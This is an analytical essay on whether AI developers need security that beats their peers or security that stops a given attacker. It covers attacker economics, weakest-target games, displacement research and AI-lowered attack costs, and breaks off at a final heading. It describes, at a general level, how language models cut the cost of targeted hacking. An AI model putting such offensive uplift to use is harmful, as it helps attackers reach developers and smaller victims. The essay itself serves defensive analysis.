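# Relative and absolute security in AI developers' threat models

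## Two standards of security and the terms needed

An AI developer can claim relative or absolute security. Relative security means being better protected than other targets, so that attackers choose those targets instead. Absolute security means being well enough protected to stop or deter a given attacker, however well protected other targets are. If a developer truthfully says that its security is ahead of its peers', a regulator, a large customer or the company's own board still has to decide whether that is enough. The answer depends on who is likely to attack and what they are after.

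Someone who applies both standards to one company can easily reach opposite verdicts. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI developers on their safety practices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first, with a C+. The experts graded against what the institute calls "absolute performance standards", so the best of the nine could still get a mediocre mark. (The index takes in a great deal besides security, from whistleblowing to military contracts, so nobody should read the C+ as a mark for how well Anthropic guards its models.)

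In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a Financial Times story on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter put both at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. That level is enough to keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had written in August that no developer of the most capable models, itself included, met the standard for defending against state attackers. If so, a state attacker could breach even the best-defended developer, whose stronger security would help only if the attacker were willing to steal from another developer instead.

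### Schneier's distinction

The idea is an old one in computer security. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained it in *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* (2011). An ordinary criminal wants a thousand credit card numbers and doesn't care whose customers they belong to. Security against him is relative, because if you are harder to rob than almost everyone else, he robs someone else. An "advanced persistent threat" is an attacker who, for whatever reason, wants to attack you in particular. Against him, it doesn't matter how your security compares with your peers', only whether you are "secure enough to keep him out".

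The criminal is an opportunistic attacker, who wants a type of gain and will take it from whichever target is easiest. The other is a targeted attacker, who wants something from a particular target and will not accept a substitute.

SC Media's *APTs* opens with a folk version of relative security, in which a scuba diver only has to swim faster than their buddy to survive a shark. It then names Google and the security firm RSA as two of the fastest swimmers in the business, and notes that both were still in the headlines over attacks. Being more secure than other targets protects a company only if the attacker doesn't care which one it hits. Some of what the intruders took from RSA concerned SecurID, the company's own system of login tokens, which a less secure company would not have had.

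Two years later, Schneier gave a more ordinary example in *Phishing Has Gotten Very Good*. Hackers broke into Coca-Cola while it was trying to buy a Chinese juice company, and explored its network for more than a month. If they wanted information about Coca-Cola's side of the deal, they couldn't have got it from another drinks company. Schneier also argued that most networks survive because most attackers are content to hit the weakest ones and leave the rest alone. A firm can therefore go years without a break-in and wrongly conclude that its security is strong.

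A developer's security can be compared with that of its peers or with the skill of a given attacker, and neither comparison can replace the other. The most secure of nine developers could still be vulnerable to that attacker, and the least secure could be safe if the attacker lacks the skill to breach any of the nine.

The word "absolute" is slightly misleading because it suggests perfection. Schneier himself thinks no network is secure against an adversary with enough skill, money and motivation. The most important case for AI is attack by states, and according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, some experts think commercial products and practices cannot currently defend internet-connected systems against them. If absolute security meant security against everyone, every developer would fail and the standard could not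 be used to tell them apart, so it is useful only when the attacker is specified.

### Skill and focus

After hackers stole files from the film studio Sony Pictures in 2014, Schneier's *Lessons from the Sony Hack* distinguished an attacker's skill from his focus, which people tend to confuse. Focus is how much the attacker cares about hitting a particular victim rather than any other.

His example of low skill and low focus is a spammer who sends millions of emails and hopes a few people click. His example of high skill and low focus is the hackers who broke into the retailer Home Depot. They wanted a large database of card numbers, and any large retailer's would have done. He thought that if Home Depot had been better protected, they "would have just moved on to an easier target". The attack on Sony is his example of high skill and high focus. The FBI attributed it to North Korea, and Sony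 was about to release a comedy about the country's dictator, so attacking a different studio would not have served the same purpose.

Schneier gave no example of low skill with high focus, but such attackers are common. One example is a man who keeps guessing at his former wife's email password. Her neighbours' weaker passwords don't protect her, because he doesn't want to read their email. She needs absolute security, which is easy to achieve in her case because a decent password and a second login step will probably keep him out.

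The Home Depot hackers were sophisticated, but relative security might well have worked on them, which shows that an attacker's focus and skill are separate. Focus determines which comparison matters, and skill determines how strong the defenses must be. Developers and their critics often argue as though an attacker's sophistication alone made relative security irrelevant.

Spam shows a weakness in the scheme, though. Relative security works only if the attacker has to choose among targets, and he doesn't have to when adding another is nearly free. Schneier counts the spammer as an opportunist, against whom relative security should be enough, but a spammer writes to everyone because one more email costs him nothing. A better filter on your machine protects you only by catching his messages, not by diverting them to somebody else.

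AI has also weakened the link between skill and resources, so estimates of an attacker's skill based on the size of his organisation will sometimes be badly wrong. In 2011 Schneier could say that a focused attacker was likely to be better funded and more skilled than the rest. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* recounts how three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The effort was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, but it was still a focused attack by three people on one of the best-funded companies in the field. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, reports Anthropic's claim that lone operators can now run hacking campaigns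 of a kind that once took a state.

### What a developer has to protect

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic distinguishes security, which means preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, from safeguards, which prevent dangerous use of them. This distinction is worth keeping because failures of the two have different consequences.

Security in this sense is chiefly about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A thief takes only a copy, so the developer may not notice the theft and can't get the copy back. Schneier made the general point in a 2012 essay on dangerous virology research, writing that once secret data become public, "there is no way to go back". The same is true of stolen weights, even if the thief keeps them private. Some developers deliberately give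 up this protection by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Nobody needs to steal these weights, and the developer can't withdraw them.

(Weights are not the only secret worth taking. RAND researchers point out that a developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, whereas its insights into training better models are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.)

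Most users of a closed model never have access to its weights. They send requests over the internet, and the developer's computers send back answers. This lets the developer use refusals, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), account checks and monitoring as misuse safeguards, to keep users from getting harmful help. The developer can also cut a user off. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside vendors had exploited a flaw to use models they weren't authorized to use, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. It shut them out within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and nobody took any weights. Access can also end for everyone at once. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days,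 as the Future of Life Institute notes, but such an order would not have stopped anyone who had stolen a copy from running it.

But cutting off access only prevents further use. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks before anyone told Anthropic, and they keep whatever they learned in that time. Similarly, banning accounts used for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, doesn't recover the outputs already collected. A developer who catches misuse early can still limit the damage, while one who catches a weight theft after the copy has left can do very little. Detection and response, which Schneier recommends to every organisation because some attackers always get in, therefore help much less against weight theft, and developers have to rely more on prevention.

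In security, a threat model is a statement of what is protected, from whom, and against which kinds of attack. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the threat model for Anthropic's weights. The company aims to protect them against cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic uses the term differently in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. There, "threat models" means "the specific ways that models might pose threats", which refers to what a model might do to the world, not who might attack the company.

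Displacement is the shift of an attack to another target, place, time or method after the original one is protected. If the Home Depot hackers moved on to another shop, that would be displacement by target. Attackers can also change method while targeting the same company. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects tighter customer checks and defences against distillation to make it harder to get at a model's abilities through ordinary use, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. Better safeguards can therefore increase the need for security.

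### Five questions, in order

A judge faced with the claim "we are ahead of our peers" can get a long way by asking the following.

1. Who is the attacker? Without a named attacker nobody can check a claim of absolute security, and nobody can tell whether relative security would do. For the leading developers the list has to include states. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from US intelligence to fight foreign espionage, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. It has to include insiders as well: The Cipher Brief recalls that in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

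2. Would a substitute satisfy them? If not, the absolute standard applies and the judge can forget about the peers. The attacker's identity doesn't settle this. A state that wants a frontier model and doesn't mind whose it is counts as an opportunistic attacker, however frightening its skills; a state that wants one company's model in particular is a targeted one. People seeking help with a crime may be easier to satisfy than either. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* contains the company's expectation that misuse for hacking "may be viable from any frontier model in the industry". Even a willing switcher needs a reason to switch, and how much harder one target must be than another before he does so is a matter for a formal model of target choice.

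3. Can they attack several targets at once? If they can, relative security fails even against an attacker with no preference, for the reason that it fails against spam. The attack that hit RSA in 2011 compromised something like 760 companies, by a count that Schneier passed on, with Google, Facebook, Cisco and Intel among them. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Those are the models of four competing developers, and being the best defended of the four did not take any of them off the list. AI probably makes this worse. Anthropic's investigators, in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), found that attackers who use it can work faster and across a broader surface with fewer resources.

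4. How long will they persist? Suppose a defence stops 99 attempts in 100. Against someone who tries once and leaves, that is excellent. Against someone who makes a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and defenders learn from having seen it, so the figure is only an illustration. But a test that measures how often a defence holds, without saying how many tries the attacker gets, leaves out half of what the judge needs.

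5. Who bears the harm if they go elsewhere? If better locks at Home Depot had sent the hackers to another retailer, Home Depot's shareholders would have been content and the other shop's customers would have lost their card numbers. A board can reasonably count that as success. A regulator can't, and the point is sharper for AI, because the victims of a stolen or misused model may be people who never dealt with any developer. If the attacker gets an equally capable model from a competitor, they are no safer than before. The same reasoning can also count in a developer's favour, which is why companies appeal to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. So a judge has to know on whose behalf he is judging before he can say whether a lead over the peers is worth anything.

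## When an attacker will switch to another target

An attacker who will accept a substitute switches to it when it pays better. What he can expect to gain from attacking target i is

pᵢ × Vᵢ − cᵢ

where pᵢ is his chance of success, Vᵢ is what success is worth to him, and cᵢ is what the attempt costs him, counting his time, his tools and the risk of punishment. A defender can lower p or raise c. It can do much less about V, which for an AI developer grows as its models improve.

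Suppose an attacker can attack only one of two developers, A and B. With invented numbers in any unit of money, an attack on A has a 10% chance of success and would win him 50, while an attack on B has a 30% chance and would win him 40. Either attack costs him 2. His expected gain is 0.10 × 50 − 2 = 3 from A and 0.30 × 40 − 2 = 10 from B, so he picks B. A's relative security has protected it, and he would still prefer B as long as an attack on A had less than a 24% chance of success.

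Now suppose A trains a much better model, worth 200 to the attacker. He expects 18 from A and still 10 from B, so he attacks A, although A is three times as hard to breach. A would have to get p below 6% to send him back to B. The security lead a developer needs therefore grows with the value of what it holds, and a company that is ahead on both capability and security can easily be the most attractive target.

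This assumes that the attacker can attack only one of the two developers. If he can carry out both attacks, he will, because he gains from each. To deter him regardless of what happens at B, A has to make p × V smaller than c. That requires a p below 4% if A's model is worth 50 to him, or below 1% if it is worth 200. A could instead raise his costs from 2 to above 5 in the first case, or above 20 in the second. Absolute security, when it works by deterrence, depends only on whether his gain from attacking A is above zero, whereas relative security depends on how that gain compares with his gain from attacking B.

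A targeted attacker fits the formula too: for him, V is close to zero everywhere except at one target.

Being more secure than other targets protects a developer less when an attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes ten independent attempts on A at 10% each succeeds at least once 65% of the time. If nothing has changed after a failure, the next attempt is again worth 3 to him, so he has reason to continue. An attacker who keeps trying until he gets in can expect V − c/p, which is 30 from A and about 33 from B. B is then worth only about a ninth more than A, whereas with a single attempt it was worth more than three times as much. If A's model were worth 54 to him instead of 50, he would prefer A. The thresholds for deterrence stay the same, because repeating an attempt that loses on average doesn't make it worthwhile.

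The formula only approximates what real attackers do, because they don't know their p in advance and some of them care more about prestige or national advantage than about money.

### Why most weak targets escape

Most people ignore most security advice and come to no harm. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley tries to explain why. The textbook threat model can't describe the situation of two billion internet users. In that model, one attacker tries every attack he knows on one defender until something works, so the defender has to block them all. But even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, and most would never face such a persistent attacker.

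Herley replaced him with an attacker who has to make a profit. His average gain, counting the failures, must exceed his average cost, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. If the gain were infinite or the cost zero, this condition would rule nothing out and the textbook model would return. Herley thinks neither happens in crime for money. (A government that puts an enormous value on one model comes closer to the first exception than any thief of bank passwords.)

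He then divided attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack, such as spam or a virus, costs little more when the number of victims doubles. These attacks reach everybody, so everyone needs a defence against them. The cost of a non-scalable attack, such as guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog, rises in proportion to the number of victims because each one takes some work. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

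An attacker who has to work on each victim must choose victims well, which is hard when few people are worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. Herley cites figures for mammograms, a test developed over decades, under which a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Signs become much less reliable as good targets become rarer. A sign that is right 90% of the time when one person in 100 is worth attacking is right only 0.09% of the time when one in 100,000 is. Most assets escape, in Herley's words, "not because they are impregnable, but because they are not targeted".

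Turning access into money is also difficult. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them, so a thief with a stolen password also needs a "mule", a person who receives the reversible payment and sends on an irreversible one. Each mule can be used only once or twice. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million.

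Very little of this reassurance applies to a leading AI developer. In the earlier *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argued that targeting individual victims is profitable only where value is visible and concentrated among a few of them. The weights of the most capable models fit that description unusually well, because only a handful of companies hold them and those companies publish how good their models are. If even three developers in nine have weights worth stealing, an attacker who needs one success in 20 could pick among the nine at random and still choose well enough. The difficulty of making money from the theft may still deter a gang that would need to find a buyer, but it won't deter a thief who wants to run the model himself.

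### The race not to be the weakest

When there are only a few visible targets, each can watch the others and try to stay better protected than they are. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, analyzed the outcome of this competition in what they call the weakest-target game.

Identical players simultaneously choose how much protection to buy, from none to full, at a fixed price per unit. They can also buy "self-insurance", such as backups, which reduces the size of a loss but not its likelihood. An attack occurs with a fixed probability. The attacker always compromises the player with the least protection, or all players tied for least, and leaves the others unharmed.

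The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of definite choices that every player would stick to given the others' choices. If all players have the same protection, any player can avoid being the target by buying very slightly more. Whoever then has the least protection does the same. Eventually the next increase would cost more than the loss it would prevent, so one player gives up and buys no protection. The others can then cut back to almost none, and the cycle starts again.

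The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks its level of protection at random from a particular distribution so that the others can't aim just above it. Suppose each of two firms can expect to lose 10 if it is the weaker one, insurance is too expensive to be worth buying, and full protection costs more than 10. By the formula of Grossklags and colleagues, each firm then spends a random amount between 0 and 10, or 5 on average. Each is also the weaker one half the time, which costs it another 5 on average. Each firm therefore loses 10 on average, the same as if it had bought no protection and suffered every attack.

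To minimize the two firms' combined loss, a planner would leave one unprotected and have the other spend almost nothing on security. Their combined loss would then be about 10 instead of 20. The planner might even set up a honeypot, a decoy computer that draws the attack away from both firms. In this game, firms that compete to be safer than each other nearly always spend too much.

The paper also analyses a more realistic version of the game, in which protection reduces the chance that an attack on the weakest player succeeds. This changes the result. If a unit of protection costs no more than a unit of insurance, the only pure equilibrium is for everybody to buy full protection, and no attack succeeds. If protection costs more, there is again no pure equilibrium.

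*Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent* (2012) describes a similar race, in which an attacker sees how strong two targets' defences are before making his one attack. If each target defends itself, they try to outspend each other until they have used up most of the value they were protecting. If they form an alliance, they spend less and are better off, even though in theory a successful attack becomes more likely. Alliances were also more profitable for the defenders in laboratory experiments.

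Grossklags and colleagues acknowledged that they simplified by treating players as identical, perfectly rational and risk-neutral, and costs as linear. Two of their assumptions fit AI developers badly. First, their attacker considers only protection, while a thief of weights also considers what the weights are worth, which is why he attacked the better-protected A once its model was worth 200. Second, they count only the players' own losses. Sacrificing one firm works well if the harm stops with that firm. If a stolen model can hurt people unconnected to any developer, a planner who counts harm to those people won't sacrifice any firm, and the firms' "excessive" spending may well be too low.

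### Who gains when the attacker moves on

Suppose that a theft from any developer costs that developer 100 and everyone else 1,000. As in the first example, the attacker values A's model at 50 and B's at 40, pays 2 for an attempt, and can afford only one attempt.

| Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Attacker's gain from A | Attacker's gain from B | He attacks | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | Public's expected loss |
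|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 13 | 10 | A | 30 | 0 | 300 |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 10 | B | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 10% | 10% | 3 | 2 | A | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 3% | 4% | −0.5 | −0.4 | nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A alone improves from 30% to 10%, it saves 30, B loses 30, and the public gains nothing. A would pay up to 30 for security that only moves the attack to B. Once A is ahead, it has no selfish reason to improve further, because nobody is attacking it. The public's loss falls to 100 only when B catches up.

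A's improvement still mattered, because if only B had cut the attacker's chance of success to 10%, the attacker would have stayed with A, where the chance was 30%. In this example, the public is safer only if both developers improve. A regulator who rewards only the leader, or worries only about the laggard, overlooks one of the two improvements needed.

In the table, a theft does the same harm whichever developer it hits, but the harm could differ. If B's model is much less dangerous than A's, diverting the thief to B does the public some good. So a developer that justifies its security by pointing to easier targets should say how dangerous those targets' models are.

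Who benefits from a defence also depends on whether attackers can see it. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, compare two burglar alarms. One comes with a sign outside the house, which sends the burglar to a neighbour. The other silently alerts the police. It doesn't make burglars less likely to choose its owner's house over a neighbour's, but if they know that some houses in the area have one, all of them become a little less attractive. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study by Ayres and Levitt of LoJack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional LoJack was up to 15 times its cost, but the buyer got less than a tenth of that benefit. Visible protection can instead benefit its buyer more than it benefits society. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2019), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, found that Italian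 banks that hired guards had fewer robberies, but over half of the robberies they avoided moved to unguarded banks nearby.

*The UN in the lab* (Kass, Fatas and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar distinction for governments facing terrorism. "Defense" reduces the impact of an attack on one country and makes the others more attractive targets. "Prevention" reduces the terrorists' ability to attack anyone. A developer that shares the technical traces of an intruder with its competitors is practising prevention, while one that advertises its strong security is mostly encouraging attackers to choose another target. Left to themselves, companies will tend to spend too much on diverting attackers and too little on disabling them.

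### Weakest links and shared suppliers

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian distinguished three ways a group's safety can depend on what its members do. If they are defending a walled city, its safety may depend on the total work they put in, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one. He called these cases total effort, weakest link and best shot.

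Theft of model weights is a weakest-link problem for the public when several developers have roughly equally dangerous models and a thief would accept any of them. Varian found that in such cases, the member with the least to gain from security relative to its cost determines the whole group's level of security. If members' costs differ, the group becomes less safe as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a member with very high security costs. Each additional company that reaches the frontier therefore increases the public's risk, even if the existing companies have good security.

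In the total-effort case, the member with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work. The others free-ride, and there is less security than there should be. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a criminal who attacks a whole population faces the total-effort case, since his profit depends on how well people protect themselves on average, not on the worst-protected person. The best-shot case leads to the same free-riding. If one developer's investigators can identify a hacking group and get its servers shut down, the other developers are safer too and have less reason to employ investigators.

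Varian's cases call for different legal remedies. When security depends on total effort, a court can make the party that could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost pay for the others' losses. When it depends on the weakest link, people generally won't take the right level of care if they must pay for every failure regardless of how careful they were. The law has to set a standard of due care and hold people liable if they fall short of it. This favours setting a minimum that every developer must meet over ranking developers. It is also one reason why companies say they can't solve the problem alone.

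He also added an adversary. The outcome then depends on two ratios: the defender's cost of effort divided by what it stands to lose, and the attacker's cost of effort divided by what he stands to win. If the defender's ratio is smaller, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the attacker's is smaller, the defender has to defend as hard as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. Suppose a unit of effort costs each side 1, a developer would lose 100 and a thief would gain 200. The thief's ratio is smaller, so he keeps attacking. But if the developer were also liable for the 1,000 that the theft would cost the public, its ratio would be smaller and the thief would give up. A developer can therefore act rationally in its own interest and still defend itself much less than the public would like.

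Kunreuther and Heal studied firms that can pass threats to each other. Their main example is two airlines that can screen the bags they check in but not the bags transferred from the other airline. Suppose a bomb costs an airline 1,000, and an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of checking one in and a 10% chance of transferring one to the other airline. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening is worth 200, more than it costs. If the other doesn't, a bomb may still arrive on transfer, so screening is worth only 180, less than it costs. Each airline therefore does best by matching the other, and there are two stable outcomes, one in which both screen and one in which neither does.

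Owners have less incentive to protect computers on a network, because an intruder on one machine may be able to reach all of them, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With ten airlines and the same figures, an airline would screen even if no others did, provided screening cost less than about 181. For a network of ten computers, Kunreuther and Heal's formula gives a limit of about 77. This limit falls towards zero as the network grows, so on a large enough network no owner has a reason to pay for security if no one else does.

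With this kind of dependence, a firm's security makes its neighbours better off, whereas in the weakest-target game it makes them worse off. AI developers are in both situations at once, because an attacker can choose among them and they also share suppliers. They rent computers from cloud companies and hire contractors, some of whom can access models they aren't supposed to use, as Anthropic learned in April.

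An attacker can gain more by breaching a shared supplier than by breaching any one of its customers. Suppose an attack on a supplier that A and B share also costs 2, succeeds 15% of the time, and would give him what both developers hold. He can expect 0.15 × (50 + 40) − 2 = 11.5, which is more than the 10 he could expect from attacking B alone. Being more secure than B then doesn't protect A, because the same breach exposes both. A developer that wants to be judged by its relative security should have to show that its defences don't all depend on a company that its rivals also use.

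### When AI cuts the cost of an attack

Herley's explanation of why weak targets escape depends on attacks requiring human effort, such as finding out the dog's name. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would soon remove this protection. Attackers used to go after software with millions of users and take from each victim whatever nearly all victims had. A model can instead read one victim's files and work out what would be most valuable in that case. It can also find thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users, which weren't worth a human's time. In May 2025 some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but Carlini and colleagues expected cheaper models to change that. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise predicts that AI agents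 will make customized attacks cheaper, which lowers c in the formula, and get more out of every system they enter, which raises V.

If the cost of an attempt falls from 2 to 0.2, the attacker can expect 4.8 from A and 11.8 from B. He still prefers B, but he can now make ten attempts for what one used to cost, so he has much less need to choose between them. To deter him, A must now get p below 0.4% instead of 4%, or below 0.1% if its model is worth 200. The absolute standard becomes ten times as strict even though the attacker is no more skilful.

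AI has not quite made targeted attacks scalable by Herley's definition, because each victim still takes some computing and the total cost still rises in proportion to the number of victims. But an attack can reach almost everyone without being scalable in that sense, as long as it costs less than the attacker can expect to get from an ordinary victim. Lower costs also make it easier to choose victims. In Herley's example, the attacker needed a sign 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. If he can make a profit with one success in 2,000 attempts instead of one in 20, the sign only has to be 5 times as common, and a test as good as a mammogram would do. AI doesn't obviously make it cheaper to get the money out, since a gang that breaks into ten times as many bank accounts still needs more money mules.

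The most likely new victims are organizations that were once too small to bother attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that many organizations that previously weren't worth an attacker's time will become viable targets, partly because AI can help disguise where an attack came from, which removes the fear of retaliation. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) gives small and medium-sized firms the same warning.

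Attackers who used to hit small victims may also use AI to go after larger, richer and perhaps better-defended ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) examines how far AI makes this possible and states that no simple equation gives the answer. In its models, attacks increase overall, but OC5 actors, the most capable of RAND's five classes of attacker, carry out fewer espionage attacks. These are mostly forecasts and model results, though they agree with what Anthropic's investigators found in September about the reach of attackers who use AI.

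More people will be able to attack a leading AI developer, and each of them will be able to try more often. The developer isn't losing any protection from obscurity, because it was always worth attacking individually.

Defenders gain from AI as well, and they may need less than one would think. Making p ten times smaller sounds very hard, but one more layer of defence that stops nine attempts in ten will do it, as long as it fails independently of the others. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, built a model on this idea. Today a worm that fails against a company once will usually fail every time, because it keeps doing the same thing. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University, asked what would happen if AI agents could make every attempt different. If an attempt has to get through n layers, each of which fails with probability p, then the chance that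 at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With one layer, p = 0.10 and N = 10, this gives the 65% from the first example. A second layer of the same quality lowers the attacker's chance of success to just under 10%, and a third lowers it to 1%. Each added layer multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs for the same chance of success. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time still limit an attacker with five attempts to a 0.1% chance, and about 25 such layers would do the same against a million attempts.

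Lohn then considered attackers who can learn. If a layer stays broken once an attacker has found a way through, the attacker can break the layers one at a time, and the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the number of layers. In that case, the defender is protected by detecting the attacker. In Lohn's example, 100,000 separate attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and every attempt carries a 5% risk of detection, after which the defender throws the attacker out and repairs the damage. The chance that even one attacker gets through all the layers is below 5%. Doubling the number of attackers would roughly double that chance, while doubling the number of layers would reduce it to about one in a hundred million.

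Speed matters more than numbers if one side gains more of it than the other. Lohn also modelled layers that only delay an intruder while the defender looks for him. If both sides become faster by the same factor, a single attack is no likelier to succeed, though there is time for more attacks. But if the defender's speed relative to the attacker's halves, the chance of getting through ten layers can rise from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 150. Lohn doesn't think that attackers will necessarily gain more speed than defenders. Much of what attackers do is already automated, and they often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can slow them down by requiring a person's approval for risky actions or by limiting how fast data can leave. AI can also check more alarms than people can, so defenders can make their alarms more sensitive.

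The results depend heavily on the layers being independent, which they seldom are in a real company. An employee with the right permissions may pass through most of them at once, and so may someone who has broken into a supplier whose software runs inside several. If an attempt has a 1% chance of finding such a shortcut, adding layers can't bring the chance of success below 1% per attempt, or below about 10% for ten independent attempts. Lohn presents the model as a starting point for debate. It shows that strong absolute security needn't be hopelessly expensive, even against very large numbers of attackers, but it doesn't show that any developer has such security.

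Easier attacks could also hurt leading developers most through their suppliers. A small contractor with access to a developer's systems used to have some of the protection that Herley described, because few attackers would have made the effort to find out that it mattered. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* lists supplier relationships, job postings and leaked passwords among the things that AI agents can now summarize for an attacker.

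## What crime research shows about displaced attacks

In the worked examples, an attacker deterred by A's defences moved on to B. Real attackers may give up instead, and criminologists have spent decades studying how many do. If every prevented crime happened somewhere else, a lock would protect only its buyer.

Some theories explain crime by the criminal's disposition, which implies that blocking one outlet sends the same amount of crime through another. The criminologist Nick Tilley answered with a thought experiment in which everybody throws away their locks and alarms. Crime would obviously go up, so adding locks must be able to bring it down. Burglars' own accounts are also evidence against a fixed amount of crime. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43% of burglars said they would look for another target when something stopped them. Some of the others took it as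 bad luck and gave up for the day.

A burglar who gives up for the day may return tomorrow, and 43% is a large share of burglars. The important questions are how much crime moves and where it goes.

### Six ways for an attack to move

Criminologists distinguish six kinds of displacement by what changes. The right-hand column gives a rough counterpart for an AI developer.

| What changes | Ordinary crime | AI developer |
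|---|---|---|
| Place | Thieves take the same model of car in another state | A thief goes to another site that holds the same weights |
| Target | Robbers choose an unguarded bank over a guarded one | A thief goes to a rival developer |
| Time | Thieves wait until the patrol has left | An intruder waits until a defence lapses |
| Method | Burglars come in by the front when they can't use the back | A thief recruits an employee instead of breaking into the network |
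| Offence | A burglar takes up shoplifting | A thief settles for research secrets instead of weights |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | Another group takes up where an exposed one left off |

A developer that relies on relative security is counting on attackers to switch to another target. If an attacker changes his method or waits instead, he is still attacking the same developer, and its lead over its peers hasn't helped it. Both kinds of shift happen. Bowers and colleagues found in 2004 that when gates closed off the alleys behind some houses, burglars began to get in through the front more often. The change took a while to appear, and burglary still fell substantially overall. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni cite evidence that ships in the North Sea moved their oil pollution from day to night once planes began to watch for it.

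Displacement can leave the public better off, for instance if burglars become shoplifters, or worse off, if the new crime is more serious than the old one.

### How researchers look for it

Studies of displacement usually compare three areas before and after a new protection is introduced. The treated area gets the protection. The buffer is a zone around the treated area that doesn't get the protection, and is where displaced crime would most likely go. The control area is similar to the treated area but far enough away to be unaffected, so it shows what would have happened without the protection.

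Suppose thefts fall from 100 to 54 in the treated area, from 100 to 99 in the buffer, and from 1,000 to 900 in the control area. The 10% fall in the control area suggests that thefts would have fallen to 90 in both the treated area and the buffer without the protection. The protection therefore prevented 36 thefts in the treated area, but a quarter of them moved to the buffer, which had 9 more thefts than expected even though its total fell. If the buffer had instead ended up with 81 thefts, 9 fewer than expected, that would have been a diffusion of benefits, meaning a fall in crime against unprotected targets near a protected one.

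The method depends on guessing where criminals would go. If they go beyond the buffer, the researchers miss the displaced thefts. If the researchers draw a very large buffer to avoid this, a few extra thefts can't be distinguished from normal variation. If displaced thefts land in the control area, they make the protection look more effective than it was, because the treated area is compared with a place where displacement has increased theft.

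The Italian study of bank guards shows how much the guess matters. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni divided the country into squares and asked whether guards at some banks in a square raised the risk of robbery at the others. With squares 50 km wide, in which a bank had 357 neighbours on average, they found no displacement. With squares 1 km wide or less, in which a bank had five neighbours or fewer, an unguarded bank's risk of robbery rose by roughly 20% when its neighbours hired guards. The robbers were moving only a few streets, so a study that used only the large squares would have wrongly reported no displacement.

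### What the reviews found

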